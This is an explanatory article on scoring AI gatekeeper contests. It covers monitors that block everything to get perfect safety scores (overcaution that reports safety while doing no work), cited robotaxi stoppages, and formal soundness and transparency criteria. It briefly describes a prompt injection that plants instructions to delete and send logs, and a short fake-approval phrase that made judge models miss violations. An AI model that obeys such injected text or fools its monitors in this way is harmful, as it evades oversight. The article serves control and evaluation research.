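# The trivially safe inaction problem in scoring AI safety-versus-performance contests

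## Gatekeeper contests and the entry that blocks everything

In a gatekeeper contest, each entrant builds a gatekeeper, a component that stands between an AI system (the controller) and whatever that system can act on. The controller proposes actions one at a time, and the gatekeeper allows, blocks or replaces each one. Entrants cannot choose or retrain the controller, and the organisers treat it as untrusted because nobody can rule out that it will do something dangerous. A good gatekeeper stops dangerous actions and otherwise lets the controller do its job.

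The trivially safe inaction problem arises when organisers score a gatekeeper contest on safety alone. A gatekeeper that blocks everything prevents all the harm the controller might have done. So does one that ignores the controller and always runs a simple, cautious substitute. Both can earn a perfect mark without being able to tell a safe action from an unsafe one, which is the ability the contest is meant to find. Contest designers have met this problem before. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe how they scored the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that repair programs, and remark that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

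### Gatekeepers, fallback controllers and specifications

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gatekeeper, which it calls a "gate", by its inputs and outputs. The gate takes in the action that the controller has just proposed, the record of actions already carried out, and the scores of any judge (a model that rates how likely the proposal is to break a rule). It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. It does this before the action takes effect, because nobody can undo a collision or, in many cases, a payment. "Gatekeeper" is also the name of a specific algorithm, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares with two closely related algorithms. That algorithm is one of many gatekeepers in the general sense.

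When a gatekeeper rejects an action, a fallback controller, also called a backup policy, has to take over running the robot or plant. It is simple and trusted, unlike the controller it replaces. Engineers have long used this pairing under the name Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The new controller performs better but carries no guarantee, so a monitor decides when to switch to the fallback, often by checking whether the fallback could still bring the system to safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how much proof the fallback itself needs. One verifies the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic heavily in advance. The other requires no such verification, arguing that the system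 can always return to the last trajectory it computed to be safe.

A safety specification states what must never happen, such as "the robot never touches a person". It must be precise because a program will decide whether an entry has broken it.

Much of the current interest in gatekeepers comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a gatekeeper that would itself be an AI. Frontier models would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specifications of safety and task success. Other models would then search for proofs that an autonomous system stays within a stated probability of harm, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. If verification failed, the system would switch to a backup policy that satisfies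 the specification in a wider range of situations but does the task less well. ARIA's launch notice, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), announced £59 million over four years and named electricity grids and clinical trials as possible uses. Dalrymple's longer list also included robots in human environments and last-mile delivery.

One of Dalrymple's sample safety specifications limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. A controller that does nothing meets any such limit, because the specification compares inaction with itself. Dalrymple did not treat such a specification as sufficient. The thesis states that a system's safety is beside the point unless people would accept the system in place of less safe alternatives, and it set the programme the goal of beating existing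 operations on both performance and robustness.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann confirmed that the machine-learning part of the programme had been cancelled and its £18 million moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The gatekeeper design remains as one application among several, and Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that must together meet specifications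 for performance as well as safety.

### How a contest runs

An episode is one run of the contest's task from start to finish. At each step, the simulator sends the controller the current situation, and the controller proposes an action. The gatekeeper allows the action, replaces it or blocks it. The simulator then carries out any resulting action and computes what happens next. Meanwhile, the organisers' violation monitor, which entrants cannot alter, reads the simulation's true state and records any breach of the safety specification.

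After many episodes, the organisers can compute two scores. The safety score, S, is the share of episodes with no violation. The performance score, P, is how much of the task is completed, as a fraction of what the controller completes without a gatekeeper.

In a physical setting, the simulator models streets, machines or a power network. In a computer-security setting, it can be a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system where mistakes do no harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly all the parts of such a contest. The controllers, mostly language models, work on a file system by naming one tool at a time: read, change permissions, write, delete, send, or HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. The task is to make an authorised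 change to a protected directory after obtaining confirmation. An episode counts as unsafe if, for instance, the controller gives itself write access before confirmation and then writes or deletes. In 39 of every 150 episodes, the first file contains a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

Baheri and Wei placed seven controllers behind one gatekeeper, which they call a shield, for 150 episodes each. Without the gatekeeper, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. They reported task success separately, which distinguishes two controllers with identical safety records behind the gatekeeper. Both were models run without randomness in their answers. The one with 7 billion parameters completed the task in 55.3% of episodes, the same as without the gatekeeper. The one with 1.5 billion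 parameters opened every episode with a forbidden call, never completed the task and always ended in a halt.

Contest rules must also specify what happens after a block. Baheri and Wei's gatekeeper asked the language model for another action and ended the episode only on the fourth consecutive block. This raised the success of a 3-billion-parameter model from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model, once blocked, went back for the confirmation it had skipped. P can therefore exceed 1 when a gatekeeper steers a poor controller back to the task. Ending the episode at the first block would have produced the same clean safety record without raising success.

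### Five entries in a delivery-robot contest

Suppose organisers run a contest using a delivery robot. A neural network, the untrusted controller, steers the robot through a simulated town and is fast but sometimes dangerous. The safety specification is that the robot never hits a person or a vehicle. The fallback controller drives slowly along a few routes that engineers have checked in advance, and stops whenever anything comes near. Five teams submit gatekeepers. All the numbers below are invented.

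| Entry | What the gatekeeper does | Safety score S | Performance score P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all | Blocks every action; the robot stays parked | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always-fallback | Rejects every action and lets the fallback controller drive | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Careful | Blocks actions that look dangerous, and many doubtful ones | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Permissive | Blocks only actions that look clearly dangerous | 0.95 | 0.92 |
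| Allow-all | Lets every action through | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In a test of 1,000 episodes, Allow-all would have violations in 300, Permissive in 50 and Careful in 10. If the unguarded controller delivers 1,000 parcels over the test, Careful delivers 800 and Always-fallback 300. Most people who wanted a delivery service would first consider Careful and Permissive, and would argue about whether Permissive's extra parcels are worth its extra collisions.

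Ranking on S alone changes the result. Block-all and Always-fallback tie for first place, Careful comes third, Permissive fourth and Allow-all last. The top two are inactive entries, which avoid violations by not acting, and their makers needed no method for recognising danger. Using P to break the tie would only put Always-fallback first, with Careful still third.

S cannot rise above 1.00, so an active gatekeeper such as Careful can at best tie with the inactive entries, however much it improves. Cutting Careful's violations from 10 in 1,000 episodes to one would be a large advance in safety engineering, but Careful would still come third. Longer tests measure S more thoroughly, which is normally good practice, but they also make a tie less likely and a win for the inactive entries more certain. If each of Careful's episodes independently has a 99% chance of being clean, Careful gets through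 150 episodes without a violation about 22% of the time (0.99 to the power 150). Over 1,000 episodes, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

### Three kinds of inactive entry

Block-all, the gatekeeper that permits only HALT in every state, is the purest case, and Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". They prove that under this gatekeeper, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero, provided that the episode does not begin in one and that halting is always possible and safe. Block-all therefore meets any risk budget, even a budget of zero.

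An entry that always hands over to the fallback controller is harder to recognise. The robot moves and delivers some parcels, so a casual observer may mistake Always-fallback for a cautious but working gatekeeper. Its 0.30 comes from the fallback controller. The gatekeeper makes the same decision at every step without examining the proposal, so replacing the untrusted controller with a better or worse one would not change the number of deliveries.

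An entry can also leave the system unchanged. Price and colleagues give the example of a "do-nothing" competitor in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where the organisers gave each machine a program with a security hole and asked for a repaired version. This competitor would return the original program, which would run as well as before but still have the hole, so the entry would look secure only until someone attacked the hole.

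The counterpart among gatekeepers is one that passes every action unchanged. It gains no advantage with a reckless controller, as Allow-all's 0.70 shows, but it earns a perfect safety score with a well-behaved one. Baheri and Wei built five gatekeepers for their sandbox from the logs of a competent agent that never went near the hazards, and two of the five forbade nothing. One of these treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, so it gave zero probability to any danger that the logs did not contain. With either of the two in place, the competent agent completed its task 99% of the time, but a hostile controller reached an unsafe state every time.

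Organisers can expose an entry that changes nothing by making the episodes more dangerous. This does not work against Block-all, and it works against Always-fallback only if the fallback controller starts to fail. More dangerous episodes would otherwise widen the lead of Block-all and Always-fallback over Careful and Permissive, which would have more chances to make a mistake.

### A fault in the scoring rule

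A team could submit Block-all cynically to win a prize, but a rule against cheating would not be enough to prevent such entries. Teams that honestly optimise the wrong score can also end up blocking everything, and several researchers have seen this happen.

Ray's calibration experiment is the clearest case. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions, 35 of which were attacks. For each judge, a standard statistical procedure then set the score above which the gatekeeper would block, to keep the chance of missing a violation below a target. At a 5% target, the resulting thresholds blocked everything for all 23 judges. The sample size would explain this. Ray split the items in half, which left 17 or 18 attacks for calibration, and procedures of this type add one imaginary miss to guard against bad luck. Even with 18 attacks and no real misses, that makes one miss in 19, or 5.3%, so no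 threshold short of blocking everything could meet the target, however good the judge. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B did get a working threshold, but it still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

Automatic design can drift the same way. Baheri and Wei's procedure for building a gatekeeper starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action at a time until the certified risk falls within the budget. If nothing else suffices, it forbids everything except HALT. They found that minimising the number of forbidden actions worked poorly, because the way to make the starting point safe with the fewest prohibitions is to block every way out of it. To produce useful gatekeepers reliably, they had to penalise forbidding each action according to how often a competent agent uses it, and to prefer steps that keep the goal within reach.

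Learning systems find inaction on their own. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes policies that learned from demonstrations by keeping certain costs low. Each state a policy visited could add to its cost, so some policies learned to end the episode early and leave the task undone. A breakdown can also cause inaction. The machine that won the Cyber Grand Challenge did nothing for roughly its last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly, as fuzyll (2016) notes in *the only winning move*.

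The makers of Careful could arrive at Block-all just as innocently if their gatekeeper had a setting for suspicion and they tuned it using S, the only number the organisers publish. Each increase in suspicion would prevent a few more collisions and raise S. S would therefore give them no reason to stop before the maximum setting, at which the robot no longer leaves the depot.

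## When doing nothing is safe, and when it is not

Block-all's perfect safety score in the delivery contest depends on where the robot starts, how the organisers word the specification and how the town behaves around a parked robot. In another contest, the same gatekeeper could come last. The argument that inaction scores perfectly has four premises:

1. Every episode starts in a safe state.
2. The specification only forbids events and never requires one.
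3. The world, left alone, produces none of the forbidden events.
4. The score counts only violations.

If all four conditions hold, an episode under Block-all begins without a violation, and neither the controller nor the surroundings can cause one later. Failing to deliver parcels does not count as a violation. Every episode therefore has no violations, and S is 1.00 however long the test runs. All four conditions hold for the delivery robot, but each fails somewhere in practice.

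### The safe set

Defining a safe starting state is harder than it looks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual mathematical treatment. It starts with the failure set, the set of states that must never occur. A function g gives each state s a safety margin, and s is in the failure set when g(s) is below zero. For the delivery robot, g could be the distance to the nearest person or vehicle, minus one centimetre.

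A state can lie outside the failure set even when failure is already unavoidable. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop. If a child steps out half a metre ahead and the robot has no room to swerve, no gatekeeper can prevent a violation, even though none has happened yet.

Oh and colleagues use controlled invariance to exclude such states. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it forever, however chance events turn out. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states, and Ω* is the largest one. The robot is outside Ω* when it is half a metre from the child, but inside it at three metres, because it can still brake in time.

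Oh and colleagues assume that every training episode starts in Ω*. Contest organisers must assume the same for a perfect score to be possible. The Cyber Grand Challenge deliberately broke this assumption by using programs that already contained security holes.

Block-all is guaranteed a perfect score only if every episode starts in a state from which doing nothing forever avoids failure. Let N be the set of these states. N is a subset of Ω*, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure, because doing nothing is itself a controller. But many states in Ω* are not in N, so an episode that starts in Ω* can still end in failure under Block-all.

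Whether a state is in N also depends on what "nothing" means physically. When a gatekeeper blocks a command to a moving robot, the motors might hold their last speed, coast or brake. With the child three metres ahead, Block-all avoids a collision if the motors brake and causes one if they hold their speed, so the contest rules have to specify what the motors do after a block.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

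A parked delivery robot is in N because people and cars go around it, and it will be just as safe in an hour.

An aircraft in cruise is in Ω*, because a competent pilot can fly it to a runway and land. It is not in N, because if a gatekeeper blocked every command, the controls would stay where they were while the wind, the terrain and the fuel level changed. Even in still air, the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel. An aircraft can also leave Ω* long before anything visibly goes wrong. Once it has too little fuel to reach any runway, no controller can save it, even though it may fly normally for another hour.

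A power grid changes faster. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, and demand changes whenever a customer switches something on. A shortfall in generation slows the spinning generators, which lowers the grid's frequency. In a 50-hertz grid whose rotating machines store enough energy to supply its full output for five seconds, a sudden 5% shortfall that nobody corrects initially lowers the frequency by about 0.25 hertz per second (50 × 0.05 ÷ 10). Within about five seconds, the frequency has dropped by a hertz, around the point where automatic equipment starts cutting customers off. A controller that leaves every setting alone will therefore break a specification against blackouts, and power-grid contests can use a do-nothing entry as a baseline for others to beat.

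Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, as a lift or a bench saw can, and fail-operational if it has to keep working through the fault, as an aircraft or a hospital ventilator does. Some systems change category during use. A surgical robot can stop safely before the first incision but perhaps not during the operation, and a car can stop safely at the kerb but not on a level crossing.

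Basing a contest on a system that must keep operating eliminates Block-all, because it would crash the aircraft, but still allows Always-fallback. If the organisers supply an autopilot that can reach the nearest runway from any starting state, a gatekeeper that hands over to it immediately has a perfect safety record but never takes passengers to their destination.

### The freezing robot problem

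A robot in a crowd may be able to stop safely at every moment and still be useless. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner (the program that chooses its path) classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

The planner predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, so each person takes up a growing area on its map. In a dense crowd, these areas merge and leave no gap, so the robot freezes. Researchers had therefore tried to prevent freezing by improving the predictions.

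In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better predictions cannot always keep a robot from getting stuck. The planner scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions, so lower scores are better. Even if the planner knows every person's future path exactly, the best available score rises as a crowd grows in a room of fixed size, because each additional person takes up more of the floor. Uncertainty about people's paths raises it further. People walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to block the robot, even if they would gladly let it through.

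The fault is the planner's assumption that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. Real pedestrians make room for one another. To fix this, Trautman predicted the robot's path and everyone else's together, and treated combinations of paths that bring any two of them too close as unlikely. For each pair at each moment, the model multiplies a combination's probability by 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, about 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. The most likely combination is then often one in which the crowd parts slightly and the robot goes through.

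In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues ran 488 trials in which a robot tried to cross six metres of a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe. The planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the full cooperative planner.

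A third planner, which the researchers call reactive, resembles an inactive entry. It could only drive straight ahead, and about ten times a second it discarded every speed with too high a collision risk and chose the fastest of the safest remaining speeds, which could be zero. Trautman and colleagues describe it as always safe by design. It stopped moving forward altogether when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Scored on safety alone, it would beat the cooperative planner, which got through much denser crowds nearly as fast as a human operator with a remote control.

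The reactive planner's failure is also easy to miss in the results. The researchers recorded no runs for it at average densities above 0.55, because the robot waited for the crowd to thin, and waiting lowered the run's average density. A contest that reported only completed journeys would not reveal the failure.

The planner with the 63% record showed caution by looking for paths that avoided everyone. This often led it to creep along the walls, which the robot could not steer precisely enough to do safely. Caution produced a perfect safety record only in the planner that responded to danger by stopping. The operator's presence a few metres away probably affected how people behaved, but this was true for all the planners.

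Freezing also has milder forms. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which the robot was still moving but had a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. It also counts a driverless car that creeps across a junction as an example of the same problem.

### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

A stationary robot in a cafeteria is a nuisance. A stationary car can block an ambulance.

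Waymo's driverless taxis have a gatekeeper on board, which Waymo (2026) describes as an independent layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and steps in if a path risks a collision. The company attributes its best-known mass stoppage to a different precaution, in which a car asks a human for confirmation.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for an answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency*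 (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) gives the city's figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so the larger counts may include some cars more than once. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

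Waiting for advice at a dark junction is a sensible way for each car to avoid a crash, but many cars waiting at once caused harm. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and such a jam is difficult to clear for a system that treats each car as independent. A contest with one robot per episode would not reveal harm of this kind.

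A count of collisions would miss nearly all of it too. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo could point to 88% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the city, but the city's supervisors asked about blocked fire engines and unanswered calls. They were no longer counting only collisions, so a stationary car could score badly on their measure.

KQED describes a California law that, from July 2026, requires driverless-car companies to staff a phone line where emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. A company that does nothing would break this law, though it would comply with one that only forbids certain events. Computer scientists call a rule that requires something to happen eventually a liveness requirement. When the rule also sets a deadline, as this one does, they call it bounded liveness.

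In Wuhan, stopping led to collisions. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police gave no cause beyond "system failure". iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" routine that halted each car where it was. Passengers climbed out amid traffic or sat stranded on an expressway, and minor collisions followed, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). iFeng says that in several of these, drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. The police reported no injuries.

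Whether those collisions count as violations depends on the wording of the rule. Under the delivery contest's specification, the robot must never hit a person or a vehicle, so a stopped robot that someone else hits has not broken the rule. If the organisers changed the rule to "no collision involves the robot", a robot that froze in a traffic lane could lose points. Whether stopping is safe would then depend on where the robot stops, and a gatekeeper would have to plan for that before blocking anything.

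Waymo said after the power cut that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and that it would give cars information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. iFeng reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require cars to manage with their onboard systems when communications or remote help fail. Under both changes, cars would do more by themselves in situations where they used to stop.

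Stoppages have continued for other reasons. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

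### Measuring harm against doing nothing

One safety specification that organisers might adopt to deal with these cases makes inaction look even better. In the 2026 version of ARIA's thesis, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened had the system not acted.

Comparing outcomes with inaction separates the harm that the controller adds from the harm that would have happened anyway. If 1% of the patients in a clinical trial will die whatever anyone does, an absolute limit of 0.1% on the probability of death would rule out every controller, even an excellent one.

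The comparison with inaction can be made on totals or case by case. On totals, the specification requires h(π) − h(0) ≤ ε, where h(π) is the probability of harm under controller π, h(0) is the probability under inaction, and ε is a small limit. Dalrymple's limit from the original thesis compares case by case and counts only harm to people whom inaction would have spared. Doing nothing satisfies both by construction.

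A hypothetical example shows how much harm this can hide. If a flood barrier never moves, a town floods in 100 out of 1,000 storms. An active controller prevents 90 of those floods but causes five others in storms that would not otherwise have flooded the town.

| Controller | Floods in 1,000 storms | Difference from doing nothing | Floods that inaction would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
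| Active | 15 | −85 | 5 |

With a limit of one in 1,000, the comparison of totals accepts both controllers and gives the active one no credit for its 85 fewer floods. The case-by-case comparison rejects the active controller because it causes five floods, which is over the limit of one, and accepts the barrier that never moves, which lets the town flood 100 times. One can defend that verdict by arguing that causing a flood is worse than allowing one, but few residents would choose that barrier.

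When inaction is certain to end in disaster, the specification has the opposite defect and lets reckless controllers pass. If an aircraft always crashes once a gatekeeper blocks every command, h(0) is 1. A controller that crashes half its flights then has a difference of −0.5 and passes easily. It also passes the case-by-case comparison, since every flight would have crashed under inaction. When inaction is perfectly safe, h(0) is zero and the specification becomes an ordinary limit on harm, which Block-all still meets.

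The organisers also have to decide when the imagined inaction begins. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in front of an ambulance. If the comparison starts at that moment, doing nothing means staying put, so the car adds no harm by continuing to block the road. If it starts before the car left the depot, doing nothing would have kept the road clear, so the ambulance's delay counts against the car.

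## What a correct gatekeeper must let through

A limit on harm, however the organisers word it, does not prevent a gatekeeper from stopping safe actions. A definition of a correct gatekeeper must also cover safe actions, or Block-all will meet it. Computer-security researchers, who build monitors to keep untrusted programs within rules, have had such a definition for over twenty years. Control engineers developed a similar one in the 1980s.

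### Soundness and transparency

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program step by step and shut it down if its next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about what the program would have done later. A safety property is a rule that something must never happen, and each breach of it occurs at a definite step. An example is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file.

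Blocking too much never breaks a rule of this kind, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the required one. The strictest possible rule permits no behaviour at all, and a monitor that enforces it is Block-all. Schneider cites this rule as the extreme case that shows the danger of over-strict rules.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, considered monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert new ones, as gatekeepers do. They set two conditions:

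- **Soundness:** everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the program's behaviour already obeys the rule, the monitor preserves its meaning.

They say that a monitor enforces a rule "conservatively" if it is sound but not necessarily transparent. They point out that such a monitor could enforce any rule by outputting nothing, or the same stream of actions whatever the program does, though this is often not useful. In the delivery contest, Block-all outputs nothing, and Always-fallback drives the same way whatever the neural network proposes. Both are sound but not transparent. Allow-all is transparent but unsound.

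"Preserves its meaning" can be strict or loose. In the strict version, each permitted action must go through unchanged before the monitor considers the next. In the loose version, the monitor may change the actions if the result is equivalent. For instance, closing a file twice is equivalent to closing it once. Ligatti and colleagues consider the strict version often right for interactive programs, where a delay can change what an action does. Delay matters for robots too, since a command to cross the road may be safe now and dangerous two seconds later. But a contest needs some tolerance, or a gatekeeper that rounds a steering angle from 10.04 to 10 degrees would count as having altered a safe action.

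Transparency is too weak a requirement when the controller is untrusted, because it protects only a controller whose behaviour is safe throughout. After one unsafe proposal, a gatekeeper could block everything for the rest of the episode and still be sound and transparent. Schneider's monitors do this when they shut a program down. In the delivery contest, the unguarded network has a violation in 30% of episodes, so such a gatekeeper would leave many parcels undelivered.

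### Counting altered actions

Ray defines a measure that does not have this gap, because it looks at actions one at a time. The utility loss of a gate g is

U(g) = P(g alters the proposed action | the proposed action is compliant),

where altering includes blocking, and a compliant action is one that does not break the specification. Block-all alters every compliant action, so its U is 1. Allow-all alters none, so its U is 0. Always-fallback also has a U of 1, unless the fallback controller happens to choose the same action as the network. U therefore exposes Always-fallback even though its robot delivers parcels.

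The gatekeeper that shuts down after the first unsafe proposal falls in between. Suppose each episode has 100 proposals, and exactly one, equally likely to come at any point, is unsafe. On average, half of the 99 safe proposals come after it, so U is 0.5.

A contest entry's false-block rate is the share of safe proposed actions that the gatekeeper blocks or alters in a test. It is most informative alongside the miss rate, the share of unsafe proposals that the gatekeeper lets through. A gatekeeper that ignores the proposals and blocks a random fraction q of them has a false-block rate of q and a miss rate of 1 − q, so the two always add up to 1. Block-all (q = 1) and Allow-all (q = 0) are the extreme cases. A sum below 1 means that the gatekeeper can, to some extent, distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The five entries might compare as follows, again with invented numbers.

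| Entry | Miss rate | False-block rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always-fallback | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Permissive | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Allow-all | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is a test for skill, but it would make a poor score because it gives a needless stop the same weight as a missed collision.

Ideally, both rates would be zero, but a gatekeeper may not have enough information for that. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that the information available before an action determines the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. If violations can look exactly like any compliant action, a gate that never misses a violation has to block every action, so block-all is the best sound entry.

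This kind of disguise can be simple. Ray left the underlying instruction unchanged but added a 16-token phrase to the text judges saw, claiming an administrator's prior approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges, and the effect on the other three was not statistically clear. If a contest's controller can mislead gatekeepers this easily, a high false-block rate may reflect the information entrants had more than their skill.

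### The perfect safety filter

For robots and other physical systems, Oh and colleagues define a correct gatekeeper state by state. Their definition uses Ω*, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. An action a is safe in state s if every state it could lead to is in Ω*, and A_safe(s) is the set of such actions. A perfect safety filter φ takes the current state and the proposed action, and returns the action to carry out. For every state s in Ω*, it must meet two conditions:

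1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A_safe(s).

A correct filter always outputs a safe action, and it passes every safe action the controller proposes unchanged. The second condition applies whatever the controller proposed earlier, so the filter cannot shut down after one bad proposal. With a parked delivery robot, Block-all meets only the first condition and Allow-all meets only the second.

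Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the controller trains behind a perfect filter, the system never leaves Ω*, even early in training when the controller's proposals are close to random. Any learning method that would normally converge still converges. With the same filter in place, the trained controller approaches the performance of the best controller that never causes a failure, and it needs no information about the filter.

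The proof depends on which actions can come out of the filter. By the first condition, only safe actions can. By the second, every safe action can, because the controller has only to propose it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. In both problems, the best achievable long-run reward V from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ·E V(s′) ],

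where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance events and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. This equation has only one solution, so the filter does not lower the best achievable reward. Under Block-all, only one action ever comes out, so the maximum is over that action alone. A filter like Careful costs performance when the best safe action is among those it blocks.

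Besides a start in Ω*, the theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded and that neither the rewards nor the system's behaviour changes over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is much harder to ensure.

The theorem does not guarantee that a perfect filter will get a performance score of 1 in a gatekeeper contest, because it compares the filtered controller with the best safe controller, while P compares the filtered controller with the unguarded one. If the delivery robot gains some of its speed by driving dangerously close to pedestrians, a perfect filter will slow it down and lower P.

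The controller in a contest is also fixed, so it cannot learn to work with the filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller that did not take its filter into account kept attempting unsafe actions, and the system "chattered" back and forth as the filter overrode them. The filter's choice of replacement action therefore matters, but the first condition requires only that the replacement be safe. One perfect filter might slow the robot down near a child, while another turns it round. A learning controller could adapt to either, but a fixed one might be turned round repeatedly.

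### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

To test the theorem, Oh and colleagues used a simulated three-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle, again without crossing the wall. They trained each controller five times from different random starting points and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

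They could not compute a perfect filter for this car, so they used two approximations. Both relied on a safety policy, a neural network trained to keep the car safe. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a near stop without a violation. The value filter used a learned estimate of how safe the situation was. For comparison, they trained two controllers without filters. One used a standard learning method, with episodes ending at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost of violations within a limit.

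The rollout filter had no violations in any of the five runs on either task. The value filter had some violations because its estimates contained errors, but it had fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filtered controllers earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the controller behind the rollout filter learned faster and earned significantly more reward than all the others, even though CPO trained for much longer before it converged. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed attempts that would have hit the wall, so the controller gathered more useful experience.

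A stationary car is safe in both tasks, so Block-all would have matched the rollout filter's record of zero violations and differed only in reward. Oh and colleagues also used both measures to tune the value filter, trying a range of safety thresholds and keeping those with the highest reward and the fewest violations.

### Permissive supervisors and minimally interfering shields

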